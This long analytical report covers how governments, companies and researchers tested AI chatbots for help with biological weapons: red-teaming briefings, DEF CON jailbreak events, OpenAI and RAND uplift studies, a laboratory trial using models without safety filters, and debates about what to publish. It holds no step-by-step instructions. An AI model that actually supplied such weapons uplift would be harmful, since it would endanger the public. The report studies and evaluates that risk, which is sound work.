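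The accounts conflict over who put the demonstration together. Esvelt is the better source on who filled the tubes, because he would know whether he had done it, while the officials knew only what Casagrande told them. By July 2024, Esvelt also had relevant experience. *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (Esvelt, 2024), his Senate testimony that month, describes an unrelated test in which his team ordered DNA fragments of a pandemic virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's approval, to find out how well the companies controlled access. The Times published its account three years after the briefing and did not say whether the colleague had confirmed it. Esvelt probably prepared the tubes, and Casagrande probably brought them in and explained them.

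Which chatbot they used is harder to establish, but ChatGPT is more likely than Claude. Hiebert's *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* (2025) names Claude, but he was retelling the story two years later and may have inferred this from Anthropic's contract with Gryphon. He also described the contents of the box as chemical ingredients rather than synthetic DNA. Chemjobber's *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024) quotes a passage from Bloomberg's article in which Casagrande warned the officials about "tools like ChatGPT," though he may have used the name because most people knew it. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* says his team evaluated Claude and other language models, so Gryphon's staff could have used ChatGPT too.

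If the chatbot was ChatGPT, the officials saw what a scientist could get from a public product, but if it was Claude, the answers may have come from Anthropic's interface for testers, which ordinary users could not access.

Griffin's reporting suggested that the early briefings were the start of a "massive undertaking by government" to rethink biological risk. This is plausible, but her sources had attended the briefing and may have overrated its influence. Anthropic was also briefing officials during these months, and the MIT paper came out in June. The first major AI announcement after the briefing did not mention biological weapons.

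### DEF CON and the July commitments

That announcement came on May 4, 2023. The evening before, a senior official told reporters on a White House call that major AI companies would open their models to thousands of testers at DEF CON, a hacker convention held each August. The testers would compare the models' behavior with two sets of government principles, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework.

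When a reporter asked which threats the government had in mind, the official listed safety and security risks, "everything from autonomous vehicles to cybersecurity," then bias, surveillance, deepfakes and lost jobs. The official did not mention biological weapons, though they could have counted as a security risk.

In *White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards*, O'Brien (2023) traced the event to a workshop in March, before Casagrande's briefing, where community college students tried to hack an AI model. Government officials noticed the workshop, and conversations there grew into a proposal for a larger test. The organizers wanted to know whether chatbots would leak private information, invent facts or assume that doctors are men.

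Biology was apparently not part of the plan, and DEF CON would have been a bad place for it. Few of the participants could have judged whether an answer about a pathogen was right, the same problem Anthropic had with its crowdworkers. It would also have been very hard to keep thousands of people from repeating a dangerous answer.

On July 21, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their systems internally and externally before release, partly to guard against biosecurity risks. Anthropic, which had paid for the Claude tests, said it had also advocated for the commitments, so it helped make such testing national policy.

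The commitments had two large gaps. They covered only future models more powerful than those already released, so they did not apply to GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 2, which Meta had released three days earlier. They also left the companies in charge of testing, so a company could hire Gryphon, as Anthropic had, and keep its promise without any government scientist seeing the model.

### What Biden ordered

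Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave agencies specific jobs and deadlines. It also required developers to report test results to the government, which the July commitments had not required.

| Agency | Task related to biology | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Require developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results, including any on biological weapons | 90 days |
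| Defense Department | Hire the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI could increase biosecurity risks | 120 days, to sign the contract |
| Department of Homeland Security | Evaluate how people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 180 days |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 180 days |
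| Energy Department | Plan tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce several kinds of threat, including biological ones | 270 days |

Two of these tasks resembled the tests that companies had already commissioned. The Energy Department was to build its own tools for testing models, and Homeland Security was to consult AI companies and outside testers about what models could do. The Defense Department only had to commission a study. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, was mainly to work on the safe use of AI in health care. Biden left most military and intelligence matters to a later memorandum.

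The reporting rule was probably the most important change for chatbots. It initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was thought to be more than any model then available had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. She warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions." CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) cites a warning from Harris as a sign that the concern had reached high levels of government.

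### The first official results

In April 2024, Homeland Security completed its report and the White House published its framework for screening DNA orders. The report set out risks and recommendations rather than scores from tests of particular chatbots. The framework applied later, when someone tries to buy genetic material, and would be useful whether they learned what to order from a chatbot or a textbook.

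The AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to models before their release. In November, it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including tests of its biological abilities. This was more than two years after OpenAI began its own tests.

The Defense Department's study took the longest. The National Academies published it in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the order that called for it.

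### Britain moved sooner

In April 2023, the month of Casagrande's briefing, the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, to lead the group. It also said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised early or priority access to their models. It later named the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

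Unlike the American effort, the taskforce was a single organization with its own money and staff and direct access to the prime minister. It could recruit people who understood language models and pair them with biologists. The United States had far more biodefense scientists, but they were scattered among departments that had no such group to work with.

Britain also published results sooner, though by less than its early start might suggest. In May 2024, six months before the joint evaluation with the Americans, its institute reported that several models had answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctoral training. The questions tested knowledge, so the result did not establish uplift, which OpenAI had tried to measure in a controlled study in January.

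British officials also depended on outside expertise, and some had left to work for AI companies. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, a reply to the British government, says that a former British official was leading the company's work on the most serious threats. Gryphon's other G7 client in October 2023 could have been Britain, but Rush did not name the country.

In late 2026 Britain set up the AI Biosecurity Lab. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the lab's resources, although part of its job is to ensure that AI like theirs doesn't help anyone make a biological weapon.

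### Why the Americans were late

Lack of access explains part of the delay, as it did for research institutes. But ChatGPT was open to anyone from November 2022, and an agency with virologists on its staff could have run a better version of the MIT exercise in a day.

The way the government divides responsibility is a more convincing explanation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, the United States has never had one agency responsible for biosecurity, which covers laboratories, public health and diplomacy. Testing chatbots would have been extra work for any of the agencies involved, and none had an obvious duty to do it.

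The government's plans were broad enough to justify a test. In its 2018 biodefense strategy, it promised to impede the misuse of biotechnology, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. When the White House released a new strategy in October 2022, OpenAI's outside experts were already at work. CSIS's *A Fireside Chat with Dr. Raj Panjabi on the National Biodefense Strategy* describes its subjects as biological threats, pandemic preparedness and global health security. An official could have read "biological threats" to include advice from a chatbot, but after COVID-19 most biodefense staff had more urgent work on outbreaks. Nabi's *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026) argued that Washington still confuses pandemics with bioweapons.

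The officials in charge of AI had the opposite problem. On the May press call, a reporter asked whether threats from AI were the business of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. The official described the kinds of risk but didn't say who was responsible for dealing with them. The people who planned the DEF CON event and the people who heard Casagrande's briefing may have had little contact with each other. By August 2026, AI and biodefense were much more closely linked. The chapter on preventing biological threats in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) starts with general-purpose AI models and ends with DNA screening and laboratory regulation.

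Reliance on contractors explains who had the expertise better than it explains the delay, because the government was Gryphon's main customer and could have hired the same virologists that Anthropic did. But an agency has to know what to ask contractors for, and in early 2023 most people who understood language models worked for the companies, as Matheny told senators that March.

The delay also looks longer in hindsight. Casagrande thought tests a year earlier would probably have shown a low risk, so an agency that had looked at chatbots in early 2022 might have lost interest. Biden signed his order 11 months after ChatGPT's release, which is fairly quick for a government. Divided responsibility best explains why agencies had not run their own tests before the April briefing. After the briefing, senior officials knew about the problem, and much of the remaining delay was probably the time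 it normally takes to write an order and set up an institute.

### Who tests models in 2026

The main federal tester is the former AI Safety Institute, which has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged it and other agencies to evaluate models for biological and other security risks. According to CSIS, an interagency taskforce called TRAINS supports this testing.

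The center has already lost some of its expertise. At the Commerce Department's standards agency, Steph Guerra, a biologist who had worked on biosecurity at the White House, built up the government's capacity to test models for security risks. She is now at RAND and discussed that effort in its *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

CAISI is small for the job. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. Paying the participants in a trial ten times the size of RAND's would take more than a third of CAISI's budget. The center has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worries critics who want its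 findings to be independent.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much biological testing the government does. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. In October, Scale AI, which built the testing platform for DEF CON, published the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. It covers chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

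The government's biodefense operation has shrunk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term, but at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full-time. Reorganizations also broke up the parts of Homeland Security and the national intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats. A White House official said the administration's commitment to addressing the risks of AI and biology was "clear and ongoing." The government has issued new rules on ordering synthetic DNA after a long delay, according to a Science headline in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

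Companies therefore remain an important source of the government's information. OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to a meeting on biological defense in July 2025, and in the summer of 2026 it briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. Panjabi (2026) argued in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the government should decide in advance which warning signs would make it act. To check for those signs without relying on a company's judgment, the government would need to test the models itself or have an independent body do so.

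## Did bioweapons scholars accept that chatbots lowered the barrier?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programs, and some others in biosecurity doubted that chatbots had lowered the barrier. They thought the hard part of making a biological weapon was laboratory skill, which a chatbot could not supply by writing clearer instructions. Later experiments partly support them. Models now outscore most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but when novices tried laboratory work in 2025, access to models made no measurable difference to how many finished the main tasks.

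### The argument from past programs

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and her colleague Kathleen Vogel interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet bioweapons programs. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she says the interviews convinced her that the main obstacle to making bioweapons was knowledge, not materials. She thinks policymakers believed otherwise because they borrowed their ideas from nuclear weapons, which nobody can build without enriched uranium or plutonium.

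In the 1970s, the Soviet Union staffed a new institute with leading virologists from a nearby university. The virologists took about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another institute trained them. The Americans had started with nobody to teach them, and their scientists said it took about two decades to feel they knew enough about their agents to use them as weapons.

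Another Soviet case comes close to testing what written instructions can do. One institute designed a bacterial weapon and sent a second institute a sample and about 400 pages of documentation. The second institute's staff tried for two years to produce the weapon and failed. The designers then came to help, and together they produced a weapon after three more years. It differed from the original because they had to adapt the process to the new site.

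Vogel found a similar problem in civilian science. She studied a New York laboratory that had built a virus from published information and commercially available materials in the early 2000s. Some people feared the experiment would give terrorists a blueprint. Vogel found that it depended on one low-tech step, preparing an extract from cells, which some people in the laboratory did better than others. A researcher from Belgium spent a year there and learned to do it, but couldn't repeat it at home, and the scientists suspected that a difference in the water was the cause.

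Biologists may say that cells look happy without being able to explain how they can tell, which is an example of tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, points out that someone in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to understand why their cultures kept failing.

The argument about chatbots has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Making a biological weapon takes hands-on skill in several specialties, and a team whose members share what they learn.
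2. Written text conveys such skill poorly.
3. Better text, which is what a chatbot provides, therefore adds little.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because attackers may lack information as well as skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all groups get the information right, one in 100 has the skill, and the two are independent. One group in 200 would then succeed. A chatbot that gave every group perfect information would double this to one in 100, even though nearly every group would still fail.

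Secrecy makes teamwork harder. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, secret programs divide their staff into separate groups, so a scientist with a problem may never meet the colleague who has solved it. Leaders also tend to prefer loyal people to competent ones, as in South Africa's program, where a dentist ran one of the facilities.

She cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, as a group that lacked the right expertise from the start. Its chief scientist had a doctorate in virology, according to Jonas Sandbrink, but the cult was working with bacteria. That fits her view that skill with one microbe is of little use with another. Sandbrink also says the scientist overlooked steps that ChatGPT could describe. If he is right, text could have supplied some of what the cult lacked, though it would still have needed the skill to carry out those steps.

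Past bioweapons efforts are limited evidence about future attackers. Few groups have tried to make these weapons, and many of those that failed were badly managed, so a well-run group might do better. The Soviet and American programs were also meant to produce weapons reliable enough for an army, while a terrorist might accept less reliable ones.

Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security raised a different difficulty, telling Semafor in 2023 that an attacker could not predict how a pathogen would behave in a human population. He noted that virologists still can't reliably predict the effect of each new strain of the COVID-19 virus, despite intense study. Such uncertainty should discourage anyone who wants a controlled result, such as harming one country and sparing another. It is less reassuring about someone who wants to do as much damage as possible, since an outbreak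 could also turn out worse than planned.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) questioned headlines suggesting that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within any malicious person's reach. Filippa Lentzos had co-written the 2022 paper on how drug-design software could propose toxic molecules, so she was unlikely to dismiss the dangers of AI.

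Ben Ouagrham-Gormley didn't rule out that AI could help. She complained that people discuss each new technology as if it removed every obstacle at once, and wanted them to ask how much it would help a particular user. She accepted that even 10% would be a lot. She would worry most about a technology that made microbes behave predictably outside the laboratory.

### Replies to the argument

Rocco Casagrande reported that models could solve common problems with a virus about as well as a postdoc, which challenges the premise that text conveys skill poorly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives a reason for doubt. Scientists who use commercial kits often ask one another online why a kit has failed. Someone explains what worked for them, but it fails for the person who asked because their laboratories' conditions differ. A chatbot that had learned from such exchanges could repeat the same unsuitable advice.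 A beginner might not know whether the advice was wrong or they had followed it badly.

One of her own stories, however, suggests that some knowledge that seems tacit just hasn't been written down. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists who measured the quality of sapphire reported results so good that Western scientists thought they had made them up. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists showed a British laboratory the trick, which he could have explained in a sentence: grease a thread with human skin oil instead of animal fat. But the British scientists still needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results. A chatbot might explain a trick like this, but scientists would still have to practice it.

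Kevin Esvelt and his co-authors on the MIT paper argued that someone without laboratory skills could get others to do the work. In this reply they disputed only the idea that the attacker's own group must have the skill, not the premise about text. The argument about secrecy still applies, because attackers must either risk exposure by telling their helpers the purpose or lose the open discussion that makes a team effective. But the old weapons programs are a poor guide to what outsiders might do without knowing the purpose. OpenAI noted in its 2024 study that the spread of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could significantly change the risk.

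Brent and McKelvey, the RAND researchers who wrote about newer models in December 2025, also disputed the need for a skilled team. They described a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success shows that a determined individual can sometimes do difficult technical work, but it is less clear what it implies for biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats biological weapons as a special case because living organisms behave unpredictably, while chemicals are more stable.

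Casagrande also told Semafor that the models were "developing extremely, extremely fast." Rapid progress doesn't refute either premise unless the new models can convey skill in ways that the old ones couldn't. The podcast's host suggested that an assistant might do this by looking at a dish of cells and telling the user whether the cells are healthy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could capture such judgment without a human involved.

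### The blogger who checked the citations

In a late 2023 post, *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn examined how policy researchers were using the early tests. The post followed every citation about biological risk in one paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. The paper was about whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download.

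1a3orn thought an argument for restricting models should meet two conditions. The models must supply information that people can't easily get elsewhere (the "principle of substitution"), and the lack of that information must be a significant obstacle to making a weapon (the "blocker principle"). Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history is mainly relevant to the blocker principle, while comparing a model with a search engine tests whether it meets the principle of substitution.

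The citations fell into three groups. One gave background on what language models could do, and another consisted of statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best evidence of all, but nobody outside the company could see the data behind them.

The last group consisted of two scientific papers, Sandbrink's, which called the risks speculative, and the MIT paper on the class exercise. 1a3orn concluded that the research cited consisted largely of one experiment without a control group, and that citing it so widely gave an illusion of evidence.

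In the post, 1a3orn also criticized the Llama 2 study by Gopal and colleagues. After critics objected to the extra training on virology papers, the researchers revised the study to say that this training had made no real difference, but they described no experiment that showed this. If 1a3orn is right, the study is weak evidence that such training doesn't help.

Commenters on *Propaganda or Science* corrected some of the post's claims. One pointed to a footnote stating that the policy paper did not claim existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have distinguished more carefully between current and future models, but replied that the paper recommended action soon because of dangers that might be far off. 1a3orn had also justified the choice of paper by saying that people in AI policy had praised it, and a commenter noted that those people were its co-authors.

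A co-author of the Llama 2 study accepted that, because the study had no group using only a search engine, it didn't show that existing models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. They stood by the study's warning about future models. Someone who worked at SecureBio, Esvelt's nonprofit, added that researchers often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws based on secret evidence must be above reproach in everything they do make public.

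1a3orn was right about the missing control group. The charge of propaganda is harder to defend. It rested largely on the fact that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organizations involved but, as a commenter noted, the foundation had also funded the Oxford institute behind a paper that 1a3orn cited for the opposite view, that knowledge is not the main obstacle.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

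OpenAI's January 2024 study made the comparison that 1a3orn wanted, between biologists and students who had GPT-4 and others who had only the internet. Gryphon's graders scored the answers to each of the five tasks from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation.

On average, biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for biologists and 0.41 for students. Innovation scores were low in every group. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, chance alone would make two or three of the 50 possible comparisons (five measures, five tasks and two groups) look significant at the usual threshold.

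OpenAI said that the difference in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also argued that the usual statistical rules suit safety tests poorly, because they mainly guard against false alarms, and a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. The result is therefore best described as weak evidence of a small benefit.

The biologists gained more than the students, but this doesn't show that chatbots help experts most, because the biologists had the research-only GPT-4 and the students had the standard version. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

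OpenAI's new study found no evidence that GPT-4 saved participants even a little time. In March 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had said the model saved its testers several hours on some questions. The new study's tasks took only about 20 to 30 minutes each, so a saving that large was not possible.

The study can't settle the dispute over tacit knowledge because it involved no laboratory work. OpenAI intended the completeness score to measure whether participants included the "tacit information" needed for key steps, but nothing a participant can write down is tacit in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's sense. OpenAI also suspected that answers written with GPT-4 scored higher partly because they were longer.

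The study does support the sceptics in one way. OpenAI found that instructions and troubleshooting tips were easier to find online than it had expected. Since bioterrorism was still rare, it inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the main obstacles. Bioterrorism could also be rare because few people want to cause a pandemic.

### What the studies added up to by the end of 2024

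*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), the review that Sara Hooker co-wrote, listed four studies of chatbots: the MIT exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and a test by Anthropic. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail for anyone to judge how significant the uplift was. Gryphon had taken part in every study except the MIT exercise.

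The reviewers concluded that existing chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. They knew of no experiment that linked better access to information with success at later stages, such as making and releasing an agent. They wanted research on the whole chain from intention to release, including materials, equipment and skills, and more attention to AI tools built for biology.

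The evidence supports the reviewers' call for research on the whole chain, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion about the size of the risk. The RAND and OpenAI studies could reliably detect only large effects, so neither could rule out a moderate one. The reviewers also wrote that every study with an internet baseline had found a non-significant increase in risk, but RAND's teams with a model did slightly worse on average than those without one, and the reviewers themselves described the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

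Peppin and Hooker worked for the research arm of Cohere, which sells language models, so they had a professional interest in the subject, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Most of their co-authors worked elsewhere, including at universities and research institutes. The review also describes the situation in 2024, when models were much weaker than those that followed.

### A test that most virologists fail

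SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, asks practical questions about laboratory methods and why an experiment went wrong, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, leading models did better than most of the virologists who took it. Claude overtook leading virologists on this test within a year.

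According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, 172 of the 279 questions require images and the other 107 use only text. Experts answered 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly.

The results are evidence against the claim that text can't convey any laboratory skill. If a written answer can correctly explain why an experiment failed, at least part of what experienced scientists know can be put into words. The test is much broader evidence for this than Casagrande's report.

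But each question already describes what went wrong, whereas a novice whose cell culture is dying would have to notice the relevant signs and describe them in a virologist's terms. Working virologists got four in five of these questions wrong, so laboratory work doesn't require a high score, and a model's high score doesn't show that its users can do such work. SecureBio also has an interest in showing that models need testing, though that wouldn't explain why models outscored virologists on the same questions.

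### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do the work. The study came from Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

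Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless substitute. The first task was a preliminary exercise in measuring small amounts of liquid. The three core tasks followed, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The last task was an analysis of RNA.

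The researchers gave each participant a goal but no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. They couldn't ask anyone for help, in person or online. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. Those assigned to use AI could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

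| Result | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who completed the study | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the result is statistically compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

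The difference in success at growing cells was not quite statistically significant among all participants (p = 0.059). It was significant among those who completed the study (p = 0.025), but the comparison of all participants is more reliable because people who drop out can differ between groups. Participants with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

The researchers then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By that estimate, the models probably helped but probably didn't triple the chance of success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

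Participants with models also got further through the work. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group got that far. With more time, some of them might have finished, or they might have met the same final obstacles as everyone else.

### What the trial says about tacit knowledge

The results partly support both sides. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This fits the view that text conveys hands-on skill poorly, since a video can show how to hold an instrument. But it also shows that people can pick up some of this skill without working beside an expert, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought was generally necessary.

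More than half of the participants without models managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Nine people completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks with no teacher. The barrier for these techniques is therefore lower than one would expect from the tacit-knowledge argument, at least in a well-equipped laboratory.

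Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often gave wrong information about it, such as incorrect genetic sequences or the wrong materials to use. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to request the right ones. If better models fix such mistakes, they could help at that step even if they don't teach manual skills.

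People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and neither did people who uploaded more images. The image result is discouraging for the idea that an assistant could help by judging cells by sight, though 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Over the study, the AI group became less convinced that models were helping them, while the other group became more convinced that models would have helped. According to *Bio hazards*, an article about the trial, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley saw a paradox in this kind of uplift, because users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

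The trial didn't cover the weapons-specific expertise that she and Vogel had studied, such as preparing an agent for release. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Because participants couldn't get help from other people, the trial also couldn't test Esvelt's point about getting others to do the work. Two funders, one of them an AI industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers said the funders had no authority over the design.

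### Newer models and trained users

The trial used models from mid-2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 only on August 18, so most of the work relied on earlier models. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They noted that newer AI systems built for biology make fewer errors in analyzing sequences, which was a weak point in the trial.

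The main newer results concern written work, so they don't show what a novice could do in a laboratory. *Beam Model Technical Report* places its model among the highest scorers on SecureBio's test. Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 also produced only written reports.

People who follow the subject are more worried than they were at the time of the trial. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (September 2026) reports that one AI safety expert warned of a "Mythos moment" for biology, referring to how suddenly Anthropic's model became able to find flaws in most software. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects chatbots to start running specialized biological software for their users. That would weaken Sandbrink's distinction between language models and biological design tools.

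Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that biological risk was hard to assess, partly because of tacit knowledge, and that testing was falling behind the models. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in a laboratory and published six months later, by which time developers had released stronger models.

A trial with novices also provides little evidence about people who already have some of the skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects trained biologists to have less to learn than beginners, though she thinks weapons work could still take them years to learn. The scientists Anthropic said it had blocked in September 2026 belonged to this group, but their case doesn't show how much a chatbot would have helped them.

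## How much did the testers publish, and what did they withhold?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Gryphon published general conclusions from the 2023 tests and withheld almost all of the questions and answers. The MIT authors published much more, including the names of viruses. Withholding dangerous questions and answers was reasonable, but OpenAI and Anthropic also left out harmless facts, such as how many biologists took part, that would have helped outsiders judge the results.

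### Why proof is hard to publish

If a tester claims that a chatbot correctly explained a difficult step in making a pathogen, the best proof is the chatbot's answer, because a virologist could check it. But publishing the answer would let other readers learn the step too. If the tester publishes only the claim, readers have to take it on trust.

A report can also do harm without containing any instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, calls this an "attention hazard" in its guidelines, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). If a company reported that its model was excellent at one stage of an attack and poor at the rest, an attacker would learn which model to use and what to ask it.

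Another reason to keep questions private is that published questions can end up in the text that later models learn from. A model that has seen the answers will score well without being more capable.

### What each group released

OpenAI published answers from the early and released versions of GPT-4 side by side for hate speech, money laundering and several other harms, removing the names of a chemical and some websites. For weapons, it published one exchange, from the released version, about information that was already online. Readers could therefore see how safety training had changed the model's answers on other subjects, but they could not make the same comparison for biology.

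Sarah Shoker explained the choice in a tweet that Gaulkin quoted: "the goal was to balance informing good-faith readers without informing bad actors." OpenAI was fairly open by the standards of the time. John Burden told Gaulkin he hadn't seen another developer devote whole paragraphs to what a real system could do in this area.

Anthropic called the details of its findings "highly sensitive." It published its conclusions and the number of hours the experts had spent, and said it was briefing governments and other laboratories on the rest. It had shared its earlier work much more freely. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* mentions a red-teaming dataset that other developers and researchers had downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. The difference makes sense, because a correct answer about a pathogen might teach an attacker something that an offensive answer would not.

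Casagrande described his Senate statement as a summary of "what can be shared publicly." It omits the questions Gryphon asked but lists their topics and how often Gryphon asked them. Five months earlier, Anthropic had published neither the topics nor the frequency, although Gryphon evidently thought both were safe to release.

The table compares these accounts with the MIT paper and the two controlled studies of January 2024.

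| Account | Questions | Answers | Scores | Model version | Testers or participants | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4, March 2023 | One example | One example and a summary | None | Two versions described, but not matched to most findings | More than 50 in all, with no figure for biology | Search engines, without figures |
| MIT paper, June 2023 | Described, with few exact wordings | Detailed summary, with viruses named | None | Chatbots named, but not matched to answers | Three groups of three or four | None |
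| Anthropic, July 2023 | None | None | None | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Casagrande, December 2023 | Seven topics | General description | "Almost all" right at least sometimes | Not stated | Not stated | None for the red-teaming |
| RAND, January 2024 | Scenarios in outline | Edited excerpts | For every team | Withheld | 45 | Internet only |
| OpenAI study, January 2024 | One of five tasks | One, redacted | Averages and raw data | Stated | 100 | Internet only |

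The last row shows how much a developer could publish without revealing the dangerous part. OpenAI withheld four of the five tasks and the full scoring rubric, but it described the design, the statistics and the participants, and offered the data for download. The one task it printed named a virus, which made it more specific than anything in the weapons section on GPT-4, but OpenAI did not print the answer.

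OpenAI also had to protect the information from its own participants. Gryphon's specialists based each task on a different agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into one weapon. Participants had to be US citizens or permanent residents, pass a criminal background check and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The biologists worked under supervision in a secure building, without their phones.

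These concerns were also one reason OpenAI limited the number of participants in its study, since every run would teach another group of people about biological threats. If four developers each ran a study of this size on two models a year, 800 people a year would take part. A study large enough to detect a small effect would expose many more people to this information.

### The MIT authors' reasons

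Soice and colleagues published their results because they found them worrying and wanted others to be able to fix the weakness. They judged the risk of publishing tolerable because none of the viruses they discussed was likely to cause a pandemic, even if someone released one on purpose.

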